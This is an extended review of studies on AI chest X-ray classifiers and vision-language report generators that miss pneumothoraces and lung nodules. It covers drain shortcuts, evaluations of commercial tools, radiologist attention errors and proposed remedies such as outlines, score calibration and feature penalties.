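The result was the same on SIIM-ACR, where HuatuoGPT-Vision, MedVLM-R1 and Qwen2.5-VL missed every pneumothorax, including the 144 largest. MedGemma's sensitivity rose from 39.6% for the smallest third to 54.9% for the largest, while Lingshu's stayed between 83% and 90%. The faintness of the finding therefore can't fully explain why the first three models failed.

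The errors were not apparent from the models' explanations. HuatuoGPT-Vision often wrote that the lungs were "well-expanded", and Qwen2.5-VL described what a pneumothorax would look like before denying that there was one. The models' probabilities did not show doubt either. When Kale and Bajwa considered only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", Qwen2.5-VL's average probability for "yes" was 2.6% on films with a pneumothorax, lower than for any other finding.

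### Whether the missing signal is air or a drain

Kale and Bajwa conclude that the failing models represent pneumothorax internally but suppress it in the answer. Their evidence comes from a simple classifier run on each model's internal numbers. On SIIM-ACR, it did slightly better for HuatuoGPT-Vision (an AUC of 0.746) than for Qwen2.5-VL. The information about pneumothorax was clearest in the first layer of Qwen2.5-VL and faded towards the output, whereas in Lingshu and MedGemma it was clearest in the later layers.

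The classifier might have detected drains instead of air. On ChestX-ray14, its AUC for Lingshu fell from 0.786 to 0.598 when the positive films were limited to the 92 without a drain. For Qwen2.5-VL it fell from 0.545 to 0.421, which is worse than guessing. The sample is small and a model supplied the drain labels, so Kale and Bajwa treat SIIM-ACR as the decisive test.

Outlines drawn by radiologists make the labels more accurate, but they don't remove the link between pneumothorax and chest tubes. If tubes were as common as they were in Li and colleagues' SIIM-ACR sample, both on films with the smallest pneumothoraces and on disease-free films, a classifier that detected only tubes would have an AUC of about 0.83, higher than either failing model reached.

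Kale and Bajwa also removed the direction in the models' internal numbers that best encoded the drain, and the AUC changed by at most 0.067. This is evidence that the classifier did not rely entirely on drains, although a network can encode the same object in more than one direction. The experiment shows that these numbers differ between films with and without a pneumothorax, but it is still unclear how much of the difference comes from the air.

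On the 150 films with a drain, Qwen2.5-VL reported one about half the time and MedGemma did so in 54.0% of cases. Without the same figures for films known to have no drain, these results don't show how well either model recognizes one.

They also don't show that the drain caused Qwen2.5-VL's misses, since the model missed every pneumothorax, whether or not a drain was present. Researchers could test for an effect by erasing the drain from the image and measuring whether the probability of "yes" rises.

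### Nodules in free-text reports

Films with nodules can show whether models leave subtle disease out of their reports, without much interference from hardware. Mizuho Nishio and colleagues at Kobe University had six models write reports on 247 films from a Japanese collection, 154 of which showed a single nodule confirmed by CT. The nodules averaged 17.3 mm. They asked five of the models for a concise report, without mentioning nodules in the prompt, and the sixth model took no prompt. Two radiologists then decided whether each report described a nodule.

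AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* gives the results for all six. The table converts its percentages into films.

| Model | Nodule reported, of 154 films with one | Nodule reported, of 93 films without one |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 42 (27.3%) | 27 (29.0%) |
| RadVLM | 17 (11.0%) | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 (7.8%) | 11 (11.8%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 (6.5%) | 6 (6.5%) |
| MedGemma-4B | 8 (5.2%) | 0 |
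| CheXpert Plus | 1 (0.6%) | 4 (4.3%) |

In the preprint *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs*, LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, but it reported nodules slightly more often on films without them than on films with them. Only RadVLM and MedGemma reported nodules more often when they were present. The models did best on obvious nodules and found few of the subtle ones.

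The films were taken with the X-rays passing from back to front, which usually means the patient could stand. Such patients seldom have drains or breathing tubes, so devices are unlikely to explain these misses. This suggests that a model can omit subtle disease even when there are no devices to describe.

MedGemma-4B mentioned 5.2% of these nodules in its reports, but when Kale and Bajwa asked it directly about the nodules in ChestX-ray14, it answered "yes" for 43.3% of them. The two tests used different films and labels, and a direct question can also produce more false alarms. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that a yes-or-no test can overstate what a model will mention unprompted.

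### Larger commercial models

Most of these audits used small open models, so their findings may not apply to the best systems of late 2026. Larger commercial models have made similar errors, though the published tests often cover old versions. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2 on more than 10,000 films. All three had high specificity and low sensitivity, whatever the size of the pneumothorax.

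Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave five commercial models 50 cases and asked for a single diagnosis for each. On the 13 plain X-rays, GPT-5 scored 31%, trainee radiologists 53% and qualified radiologists 89%. The researchers chose difficult cases from all parts of the body, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on routine chest films.

Newer models have done better on an easier task, answering questions that name the finding. The commercial models that Gurram and colleagues tested this way, including Gemini 4 Argon, were right about most unedited images with a lesion. The experiment did not test whether the models would include the finding in a report.

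### Scores that reward stock phrases

A report generator can omit nearly everything specific to a patient and still score well. Many measures of report quality compare the generated report's wording with the radiologist's, and most reports on normal films use the same few sentences.

*Measuring What VLMs Don't Say* (Parikh, Feragen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write chest X-ray reports and tested it on 2,000 films. The model chose each word either by taking the most likely one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random from the likely ones, and nothing else changed. The table compares greedy decoding with a moderately random setting. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they share.

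| | Greedy | Random (temperature 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Different reports, as a share of all reports | 0.3% | 97.05% |
| BERTScore | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.19 |

A share of 0.3% means about six different reports for 2,000 patients. Among the radiologists' reports, 82% were unique. The two most predictable settings used only 22 to 38 different words, about 5% of the radiologists' vocabulary, yet had the highest BERTScores.

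The reports generated with greedy decoding left out devices as well as disease. In the radiologists' reports, the abbreviation for an implanted defibrillator was more common for men. That difference disappeared in the generated reports, as did the differences for nearly all the words strongly associated with one sex. A model that repeats stock phrases for a normal film will omit a device as well as a pneumothorax, so this type of omission can't explain why a model mentions one but not the other.

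More varied reports aren't necessarily more accurate. Parikh and colleagues found that when a model made random choices while writing reports, it linked some words to one sex in ways the radiologists' reports did not. At a low level of randomness, for example, it associated pneumothorax with men. The study measured vocabulary and did not check whether each finding was on the film.

Training data can add to a model's stock phrases. About 300,000 of the Mayo Clinic reports used for MAIRA-X had findings of four words or fewer, usually because the film was normal. The developers replaced these with a standard text that includes the sentence "No pneumothorax or pleural effusion." The original radiologists may well have meant that, but the change gave the model about 300,000 identical examples of the sentence.

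### Findings that nobody asked for

An instruction can also narrow a report. In the written scenarios that Shin used, four models were asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. GPT-4o-mini reported the dangerous second finding in 9% of cases, GPT-4o in about the same share, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the four ever mentioned the second finding.

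In a smaller test of 24 scenarios, GPT-5 also left out the second finding every time under narrow instructions. However, many of its responses were empty, which left only 9 to 21 pairs for each comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the finding in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%, even when the instruction ruled that out. So a more capable model is not always more likely to volunteer a finding.

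Response length seems to affect whether models mention a second finding. Adding one specific question about the nodule cut the average response from 1,770 characters to 189, and mentions of the second finding almost disappeared. With three questions, responses averaged 1,046 characters and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models still never mentioned it.

The image experiment is much weaker. Of its 12 pictures, two weren't radiographs and two others were duplicates. When asked to count ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned a star pasted onto the lung, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it 50% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54%. With an open instruction, the four models reported it 79–96% of the time. Leaving out the faulty pictures did not reverse any of the comparisons. However, with the open instruction, GPT-4o also reported an artificial object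 on 36% of the pictures without one, so some of its correct reports may have been guesses.

Shin always used a nodule as the requested finding in the radiology scenarios. A hospital might instead ask a model only whether a tube is in the right place, as Güzel and colleagues did. Neither study tested whether that question makes a model omit a pneumothorax it would otherwise report. This experiment would be simple, and it would be useful because inserting a line can cause a pneumothorax.

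Shin added a second reader as a possible fix. GPT-4o-mini wrote a narrow report for each of 24 scenarios and left out the dangerous finding every time. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report with the original description and asked it to flag anything critical that was missing. It caught all 24 omissions, and it raised three false alerts on 24 matched scenarios with no second finding.

But the second reader worked from the written description. Given a real film, a second model that can't recognize a faint pleural line would approve the same incomplete report.

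## Missed diagnoses in clinical use

A model that misses a pneumothorax on a test film does not harm anyone, because doctors have already dealt with the patient. A case report of this failure in clinical use would need a finding that the software missed, a medical device on the same film, and evidence that the device caused the miss. No published patient case appears to have all three.

The third condition is the hardest to meet because someone would have to run the same version of the software on a copy of the film with the device erased and see whether it then flagged the finding. The drain shortcut mainly endangers patients who have no drain, so the evidence for a case it caused would instead be an untreated pneumothorax that the software missed on the real film but flagged once someone had edited a drain into it.

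A miss by the software doesn't necessarily harm the patient. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence model for detection of pneumothorax* (Hillis, Bizzo and colleagues, 2022) lists eight pneumothorax tools cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), all of them triage devices. These tools move suspicious films up the queue. A film that the tool misses keeps its ordinary place, and a radiologist still reads it. The patient is harmed only if the delay matters or the radiologist also misses the finding.

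The risk would be greater if hospitals used software to decide which films need no radiologist. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a test of a commercial tool in that role, although the tool was not approved for it. The tool's rate of critical misses was equal to or lower than the radiologists'.

The lack of a published case is only weak evidence that such misses are rare. A hospital that discovers a missed pneumothorax may never check what the software did with the film, let alone why. Incidents can also appear in the FDA's adverse event database, court records or safety bulletins without being reported in a journal.

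### The nearest published cases

Miravent, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *When the Diaphragm Deceives*, describe an 87-year-old man who came to a Portuguese emergency centre short of breath, with fluid around both lungs. The fluid on the left was obvious, but the fluid on the right lay under the lung and looked like a raised diaphragm. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial classifier, scored the left side 97% and the right side 77%. Ultrasound confirmed the fluid on the right.

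The film had a conspicuous finding next to a faint one, and the software gave the faint one a lower score. But it flagged both, and neither was a device. Miravent and colleagues attribute the lower score to the unusual position of the fluid. The setting is still relevant because no radiologist read the film, so a finding the software missed entirely would have had one less chance of being caught.

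In another case involving a device, the software made the opposite error, a false positive. According to a second-hand account on the website RT Medical, the cardiologist Fulvio Cacciapuoti and colleagues reported the case in *Emergency Radiology*. An 81-year-old man had just received a pacemaker on his left side, and the software flagged a pneumothorax at the top of his right lung. The doctors doubted the finding but ordered more imaging, which showed no pneumothorax.

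This was a false alarm, so it isn't an example of missed disease. It isn't clear that the pacemaker caused the false alarm, since the device was on the other side of the chest. RT Medical says only that the software had no information about the procedure. A pneumothorax after a pacemaker implant nearly always occurs on the side of the implant. The doctors were still right to check, because Lo and Chen (2022), in *A rare complication after the implantation of a cardiac implantable electronic device*, describe a pneumothorax on the opposite side and warn that the first X-ray may not show it.

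Some case series could not have included a missed diagnosis because they selected only patients whose films the software had flagged. *Clinical Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, for example, presents three intensive care patients with COVID-19, identified by searching for films on which a portable X-ray machine's software had detected a possible pneumothorax.

### How often commercial tools miss a pneumothorax

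Evaluations of commercial tools give a better idea of how often misses happen. In *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran four products on films of 2,040 consecutive patients from Danish hospitals. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings* lists the products as Annalise Enterprise CXR, Milvue's SmartUrgencies, Oxipit's ChestEye and Siemens' AI-Rad Companion. Two thoracic radiologists, who had access to earlier and later images, set the correct answers.

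The tools detected 63% to 90% of the pneumothoraces. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023) puts the number of pneumothoraces at 78, so each tool missed roughly 8 to 29. It also shows two films that radiologists had read correctly in their original reports. On one, three tools missed a very faint pneumothorax at the top of the right lung, and the fourth detected it only at its more sensitive setting. On the other, taken after a doctor had inserted a central line, all four flagged a skin fold as a pneumothorax.

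Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID on a harder set of films, from emergency and intensive care patients lying on their backs. Each patient also had a CT scan within six hours. The University of Tokyo Hospital had used the software in practice since 2023. CXR-AID missed only one large pneumothorax but more than half of the small ones.

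Morton's *AI helps radiologists spot pneumothorax faster on ICU chest x-rays* reports that a Cleveland hospital ran GE's Critical Care Suite on 12,728 routine intensive care films. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI shines in 'real-world' setting* gives the tool's sensitivity as 60%, measured against the radiologists' final reports. The software therefore missed 40% of the pneumothoraces that radiologists reported. The comparison can't reveal any that both the software and the radiologists missed.

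The table shows the sensitivity of the tools by size. Plesner and colleagues' figures by size also include fluid around the lung.

| Evaluation | All pneumothoraces | Larger | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillis and colleagues, Annalise | 94.3% | 98.9% (2 cm or more) | 86.6% (under 2 cm) |
| Nakamura and colleagues, CXR-AID | 61.0% | 97.4% (over 35 mm on CT) | 44.9% (35 mm or less) |
| AuntMinnie, Critical Care Suite | 60% | 89% (moderate to large) | not given |
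| Plesner and colleagues, four tools | 63–90% | 81–100% | 9–94% |

Annalise's 86.6% and CXR-AID's 44.9% for small pneumothoraces aren't directly comparable, because the two studies set the correct answers differently. Hillis and colleagues' radiologists used the X-ray alone, so a pneumothorax that nobody could see on it did not count. Nakamura and colleagues used CT, which also detects pneumothoraces that don't show on an X-ray. Sensitivity also depends on the threshold. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* found that the sensitivity of Siemens' tool fell from 70% at the lowest threshold setting to 30% at the highest. The radiologists' reports in that study also reached only 70%, but just 2% of the patients had a pneumothorax, so the study's sensitivity figures are based on few cases.

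Pneumothorax alerts would be most useful for patients who have no drain yet. Films taken straight after a lung biopsy come closest to showing such patients, since any drain usually goes in after the film. AuntMinnie's *AI detects pneumothorax after lung needle biopsies* describes a comparison of two groups of 676 such films. Radiologists working without software detected 67.1% of 152 pneumothoraces, missing about 50, and radiologists working with it detected 85.4% of 123, missing about 18. The groups contained different films, so the software may not account for the whole difference, but the result suggests that a commercial tool can help radiologists detect pneumothoraces that have not been drained.

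### Commercial tools on films with and without drains

Two of these evaluations counted drains. Hillis and colleagues tested Annalise's triage tool on 985 films from four US hospitals, and three radiologists recorded whether each film showed a drain. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Films | Pneumothorax: flagged | Pneumothorax: missed | None: flagged | None: unflagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
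|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 142 | 2 | 25 | 22 | 98.6% | 46.8% |
| Without a drain | 268 | 23 | 19 | 484 | 92.1% | 96.2% |

The tool missed 25 pneumothoraces, 23 of them on films without a drain. It also flagged more than half of the films that showed a drain but no pneumothorax. We would expect both results if a drain raises the tool's score.

Small size could also explain the misses. Of the 25 missed pneumothoraces, 22 were under 2 cm, so at least 20 were both small and undrained, and the paper doesn't break the results down by size and drain together. However, 107 of the undrained films showed a tension pneumothorax, and the tool flagged all of them, which raises its overall sensitivity on undrained films. Without the tension cases, sensitivity is 87.5% on films without a drain and 98.4% on films with one.

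The size of the pneumothorax can't explain the false alarms, since these patients had no visible pneumothorax. Some of the alarms may have been correct, though, because Hillis and colleagues' radiologists could have missed a little air beside a drain. They could not see the patients' histories or CT scans, and they found a pneumothorax on only 435 of the 500 films in the study whose original reports described one.

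Hillis and colleagues suggest that the model may use the drain as a cue, or may flag pneumothoraces that have resolved. They found a similar loss of specificity on films with air under the skin, which often accompanies a pneumothorax. Specificity fell much less with other lines, tubes and devices, from 93.6% without them to 88.5% with them. The model therefore seems to respond more to signs associated with pneumothorax than to hardware in general.

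The 2021 study of Annalise's classifier found no drop in AUC on films without a chest drain, but its comparison left out healed or healthy lungs with a drain, where the extra false alarms appear. The tool again did well on films without a drain in a 2022 study, with an AUC of 0.982. Annalise paid for both studies.

In the Tokyo study, by contrast, CXR-AID detected pneumothoraces at nearly the same rate with a chest tube (34 of 50, or 68%) as without one (42 of 64, or 66%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 percentage points higher without a tube to 20 points higher with one, a range that easily includes the gap Hillis and colleagues found. Nakamura and colleagues also counted a detection only if the heatmap covered the trapped air, so a response to a tube elsewhere in the chest would not have counted.

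Plesner and colleagues broke down their results by the size of the finding, the number of other findings and the direction of the X-ray beam, but not by device.

Including films with drains in the study a manufacturer submits for clearance can change the result considerably. If Hillis and colleagues had left these films out, the tool's specificity would have risen from 92.0% to 96.2% and its sensitivity would have fallen from 94.3% to 92.1%. Other manufacturers may have left them out, so a hospital choosing a tool would have to check each clearance summary.

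Including drained films doesn't guarantee a good test either. Hillis and colleagues judged the tool by an AUC above 0.95, a benchmark they took from the FDA, and also referred to benchmarks of 80% for sensitivity and specificity. On a test set like the one from Munich, where about 75% of the diseased films showed drains, a tool that ranked and flagged every drained pneumothorax perfectly could reach an overall AUC of 0.95 with an AUC of only 0.80 on the undrained cases. It could also reach a sensitivity of 80% while missing four out of five undrained cases.

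These evaluations may be a poor guide to the newest products. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September the FDA cleared one of the first chest X-ray tools built on a foundation model, a large network that developers pretrain on many images and then adapt. The tool covers pneumothorax and lung nodules, among other findings.

### Whether a radiologist would catch the miss

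Radiologists can also overlook a faint finding beside an obvious one. They become more likely to miss a second abnormality after finding a first, an error known as satisfaction of search. In Orenstein's *The Gorilla in the Room*, Michael Bruno, a radiologist who has written a book on diagnostic error, says eye-tracking studies show that radiologists keep searching after the first finding, although the term implies that they stop too early. He suspects that the first finding captures their attention.

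*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of experiments and case reports, describes the human case closest to the tube problem. Doctors using a CT scan to confirm the position of hardware before surgery missed a collapsed lung. A single case can't show that checking the hardware caused the miss. Doctors also overlook hardware. In another case in the review, radiologists, emergency doctors and intensive care doctors all missed a guidewire left inside a patient.

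In the 2013 study that Shin drew on, 20 of the 24 radiologists missed a picture of a gorilla on the last of five CT scans, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

In a later study, Hults and colleagues used real disease instead of a gorilla. Of 50 radiologists searching for lung nodules, 33 failed to report a large breast mass on the final scan, and 15 failed to report swollen lymph nodes. In a second experiment, the researchers asked radiologists to report a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the mass. Presumably, most of the radiologists in the first experiment could have recognized the mass if they had been looking for it.

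These results apply only partly to pneumothorax. Hults and colleagues reserve the term inattentional blindness for objects that are completely unexpected and irrelevant to the task. A radiologist checking a film after a central line is inserted expects that there might be a pneumothorax. A radiologist who only has to confirm the position of a feeding tube may not expect one, so the results apply better to that case. In both experiments the distracting task was to find nodules, so neither measured the effect of a tube.

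In a Tokyo reader study of commercial software, six intensive care doctors read each film without the software and then again with its heatmap. The residents' sensitivity rose from 46.8% to 57.3%. The experts' sensitivity hardly changed (65.6% to 68.0%), though they raised fewer false alarms. Neither group improved significantly on small pneumothoraces.

The experts missed 34.4% of the pneumothoraces on their own, and the software missed 39.0%. If those misses were unrelated, both would miss only about 13%, and experts who accepted every correct flag would reach a sensitivity of about 87%. With the software's help, they reached 68%. Either the experts and the software tended to miss the same pneumothoraces, or the experts rejected many correct flags. Shared misses would be unsurprising for small pneumothoraces on films of patients lying down, where there may be very little to see.

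Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, had 18 readers in Taiwan judge 125 films without software and, a month later, with it. Junior radiographers improved the most, from an AUC of 0.607 to 0.837, while radiologists went from 0.908 to 0.933. Every group using the software still scored lower than the software alone (0.965), so the readers evidently didn't simply adopt its answers. Because all of them read without it first, some of the improvement may come from practice.

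A test of overreliance requires deliberately giving readers wrong advice, which neither study did. The Tokyo doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw the heatmap. A doctor who sees the software's result first might look less carefully at a film it has not flagged. RT Medical argues that readers tend to find the absence of a flag reassuring, but offers no measurements. An informative trial would include films with a visible pneumothorax that the software had missed, and compare readers who saw the software's result with readers who did not.

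Doctors can also trust software too little. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* notes that doctors override about half of the rule-based warnings in electronic records. Radiologists who use image-reading software must instead find the rare wrong answer among many correct ones. Paul Yi, a radiologist, says in the article that this "requires a whole mental rewiring".

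### Where the likeness to models ends

Satisfaction of search is a misleading explanation for why a classifier reports a drain but misses a pneumothorax. A classifier computes all its scores in one pass, so detecting the drain doesn't take time away from the pleural line. If satisfaction of search were the cause, there would also be more missed pneumothoraces on films with a drain, but Annalise's tool missed far fewer on those films.

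Report generators are a somewhat better match, because what they have already written about a tube affects what they write next. Shin's written scenarios showed that models that follow instructions also share the weakness found in the breast-mass experiment. Lauren Williams, who led that experiment, says in Orenstein's article that an algorithm trained to detect only one type of abnormality will have the same limitations as a person told to look for only one.

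The remedy may be different for models, however. A broader instruction was enough to make nearly all the radiologists notice the breast mass. A classifier takes no instructions, and a vision-language model that can't distinguish a faint pleural line from healthy lung will miss it even when asked about it directly.

A classifier that works only from the image is also unaffected by the clinical question that prompted the X-ray. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports a study of lung nodules that radiologists had missed on chest X-rays, many of them on films ordered because of an injury. The commercial tool qXR-LN found two of the three nodules on those films. Three nodules are too few to provide more than a hint, and the tool's detection rate across the study was only 26.7%.

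## Trials of remedies

A successful remedy would help a model find a pneumothorax in a patient without a drain, without flagging many more healthy patients. Making the model respond less to drains isn't enough, because a model that ignores drains can still miss the pneumothorax. Annalise gave drains their own label, the RoentMod team retrained on edited films, and Shin had a second model check reports for omissions. Other researchers have added outlines to the training labels, corrected the scores, penalized the use of tube-related features, or steered report generators towards particular parts of the film.

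### Outlining the air

Labels taken from reports don't mark where the disease is on the film, so Rueckel and colleagues added that information. Annotators marked points along the edge of the collapsed lung and along the chest wall, then joined them into a shape enclosing the air. One part of the network learned to draw this shape on new films, and a second part gave each film a probability of pneumothorax. If the network outlines the drain instead of the air, the training loss rises even when the diagnosis is right.

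The team compared two prototypes on the Munich test set. The AUCs are for pneumothorax on one side, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training films | 112,120 | 75,067 |
| Training films with a pneumothorax | 4,992 | 3,993 |
| Share of those with an outline | 47% | 100% |
| AUC, all cases | 0.726 (0.703–0.748) | 0.877 (0.861–0.893) |
| AUC, cases with a drain | 0.767 (0.744–0.791) | 0.892 (0.876–0.909) |
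| AUC, cases without a drain | 0.601 (0.555–0.647) | 0.831 (0.795–0.868) |

The AUC rose by 0.230 on cases without a drain and by 0.125 on cases with one. The hardest comparison was between undrained pneumothoraces and healthy films with a drain. Algorithm 1 did no better than chance on it at any pneumothorax size, but Algorithm 2 did significantly better than chance when the air gap was wider than 1 cm.

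For pneumothoraces under 1 cm, Algorithm 2's performance still differed clearly depending on whether a drain was present. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that the training set had too few small cases, since annotators could outline only those that were large enough. The method therefore helped least with the faintest pneumothoraces.

The outlines may not fully explain Algorithm 2's performance. Algorithm 2 was also trained on films from several hospitals, with 3.4% from Munich itself, and it used no positive labels taken from reports. Algorithm 1 had outlines for nearly half of its positive films, yet it scored 0.726, below the 0.778 of an older algorithm without any outlines. Isolating their effect would require training the same network on the same films with and without the outlines.

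### Correcting the scores for drain status

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen correct a trained network's scores without changing the network itself. They built a strong shortcut into their training sets from CheXpert and SIIM-ACR. In both, 75% of the positives had a drain and 75% of the negatives had none.

Each test set had 25 films for every combination of pneumothorax and drain, present or absent. An "aligned" AUC compares pneumothoraces with a drain against healthy films without one, so a model can score well by detecting the drain. A "misaligned" AUC compares pneumothoraces without a drain against healthy films with one, so relying on the drain lowers the score.

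Suppose half of the training films show a pneumothorax. The disease is then present on 75% of films with a drain and 25% of films without one. Ordinary training builds both rates into the scores. The correction removes the difference by dividing the odds by 3 for films with a drain and multiplying them by 3 for films without. A score of 0.60 on a film with a drain (odds of 1.5) becomes 0.33, and a score of 0.40 on a film without a drain (odds of 0.67) becomes 0.67. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve to each group of validation films, with the films weighted so that disease was equally common in both groups.

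They also tried score matching, a penalty applied during training. Among diseased films, the penalty grows with the difference between the average scores with and without a drain. A second term does the same for healthy films. The table gives results on CheXpert for a DenseNet, the type of network behind CheXNet, and for a classifier on top of MedImageInsight, a large pretrained encoder that stayed fixed.

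| Model | Remedy | Aligned AUC | Misaligned AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | None | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| DenseNet | Corrected scores | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedImageInsight | None | 0.899 | 0.640 |
| MedImageInsight | Corrected scores | 0.731 | 0.895 |
| MedImageInsight | Score matching | 0.773 | 0.890 |

Before the correction, the DenseNet ranked a healthy film with a drain above an undrained pneumothorax in 77% of pairs. Afterwards, it ranked 73% of each kind of pair correctly. A model that detected only drains couldn't exceed an AUC of 0.5 on both kinds, so the DenseNet had learned something else about pneumothorax. With 25 films in each group, however, an AUC of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.87. The paper's margins are much narrower because they cover only the variation between ten training runs.

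The correction can't make a network better at telling an undrained pneumothorax from an undrained healthy lung. It raises all undrained scores by the same rule, so their order stays the same as long as the correction curve always rises. For these patients, it works like a lower threshold, finding more pneumothoraces but also raising more false alarms. A hospital could get much the same result by using separate thresholds for films with and without a drain. Score matching can change the order, but the paper doesn't report an AUC for undrained films alone.

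The gain on misaligned pairs also came with a lower AUC on aligned pairs, which are far more common in practice. If drains were as frequent as in the Munich test set, about 65% of pairs would be aligned and 3% misaligned, so the overall AUC could fall even as the misaligned AUC improved. For MedImageInsight, the correction may have gone too far, since the misaligned AUC was well above the aligned one afterward, but the same pattern would appear if the undrained pneumothoraces were easier to see.

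Correcting scores also requires detecting whether each new film shows a drain, while score matching needs drain labels only during training. In the invented example, a score of 0.60 on a film with a drain should drop to 0.33, but it would rise to 0.82 if the software missed the drain.

### Training against tube-related features

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, try to stop a classifier from using the part of its internal numbers that encodes the drain. They trained on 1,152 CheXpert films, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither, so the labels gave no reason to prefer the air to the drain. The method has five steps:

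1. RAD-DINO, whose weights stay fixed, turns each film into 768 numbers.
2. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the encoder's output as a combination of a few "features" from a stock of 12,288. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as a tube.
3. The team keeps the 120 features that best separate films with a pneumothorax from films without one. For each feature, a language model (Claude Opus 5.5) examines the five films with the strongest response and gives a score from 0 to 10 for how clearly the feature marks a tube.
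4. The 24 features with scores of 8 or more sort another set of films into those that seem to show a tube and those that don't. Subtracting one group's average numbers from the other's gives a "tube direction". Further directions capture differences such as the side and angle of the tube.
5. The final classifier learns to detect pneumothorax and pays a penalty if its score changes along these directions.

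The final classifier is linear. It multiplies the 768 numbers, *z*, by a list of weights, *w*, and adds a constant. If *v* is a tube direction of length 1, moving one unit along it changes the score by *w* · *v*. In its simplest form, the method minimizes

loss = ordinary loss + *λ*(*w* · *v*)²,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The encoder still represents the drain, but a large penalty makes the classifier's score almost independent of it.

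The test set had 25 films in each of the four combinations, and Fel and colleagues measured accuracy in whichever group did worst. The classifier reached 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when trained on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result, as did some versions with a prompt that never mentioned drains and asked the language model for any cue that wasn't evidence of pneumothorax. The cues found with that prompt also included heart-monitor wires, lettering and image borders.

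An accuracy of 56% is 14 correct out of 25 films, with a confidence interval of about 37% to 73%, so the test can show a large improvement over ordinary training but not a small advantage over balanced training. The accuracy is also poor in absolute terms, since flipping a coin would get half of each group right on average.

In the same paper, the penalties worked much better on photographs of birds, where the background always matched the type of bird during training. They raised accuracy in the worst group from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. A thin pleural line is harder to detect than a bird, even after a network stops relying on shortcuts. The chest encoder also stayed fixed, so it could not learn a better representation of the air.

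A penalty may also fail when the encoder can change. In the bird experiments, the network could move information about the background to a new direction that the penalty didn't cover, so the team had to recalculate the direction during training.

Even with the language model, the team still needed drain labels to select equal numbers of films with and without a drain for step 4, and to choose the settings that worked best on validation films. A hospital that did not know what shortcut its model was using could not do either.

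### Learning from a teacher without the shortcut

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Boland and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, use it to combine a small clean dataset with a large biased one. They first fine-tune the teacher on the small dataset, where the shortcut doesn't predict the disease. The student then trains on the large dataset while also learning to match the teacher's intermediate layers. Matching only the final answer would leave the student freer to reach that answer through the shortcut.

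For drains, someone would first have to assemble films on which a drain doesn't predict a pneumothorax, which requires reliable labels for both drains and pneumothoraces. The teacher model also has to learn to recognize the pleural line from this small set. Otherwise, the student model may learn to ignore drains without learning to recognize a pneumothorax.

### Steering a report generator towards the lungs and heart

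Most remedies for report generators are meant to improve reports in general, and their developers didn't score films with and without devices separately. In *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention*, Muñiz-De-León, Rosales-de-Golferichs and colleagues (2025) built a small generator from a fixed image encoder and GPT-2, an early language model. Separate software produces a mask of the lungs and heart on a 32-by-32 grid, which matches the model's 1,024 image tokens. The team blurs this mask heavily for the first of GPT-2's 12 layers and less for each later one, leaving it quite sharp in the last, and adds it to the attention scores before the softmax.

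The softmax uses exponentials, so adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its weight by about 2.7 relative to a token whose score is unchanged. The model can still use the rest of the film. A stricter version that blocked everything outside the mask did worse.

In models trained on 8,000 studies, adding the mask raised the F1 score over all 14 CheXpert labels from 0.170 to 0.316. RadGraph F1, which measures whether a report names the right findings and body parts and links them correctly, rose only from 0.147 to 0.161. The final model was trained on about 18 times as many studies and reached an F1 of 0.323 on the labels, compared with 0.581 for MAIRA-2. There was no model trained on the same data without a mask to compare it with. Muñiz-De-León and colleagues acknowledge that the mask may only have helped the model learn faster.

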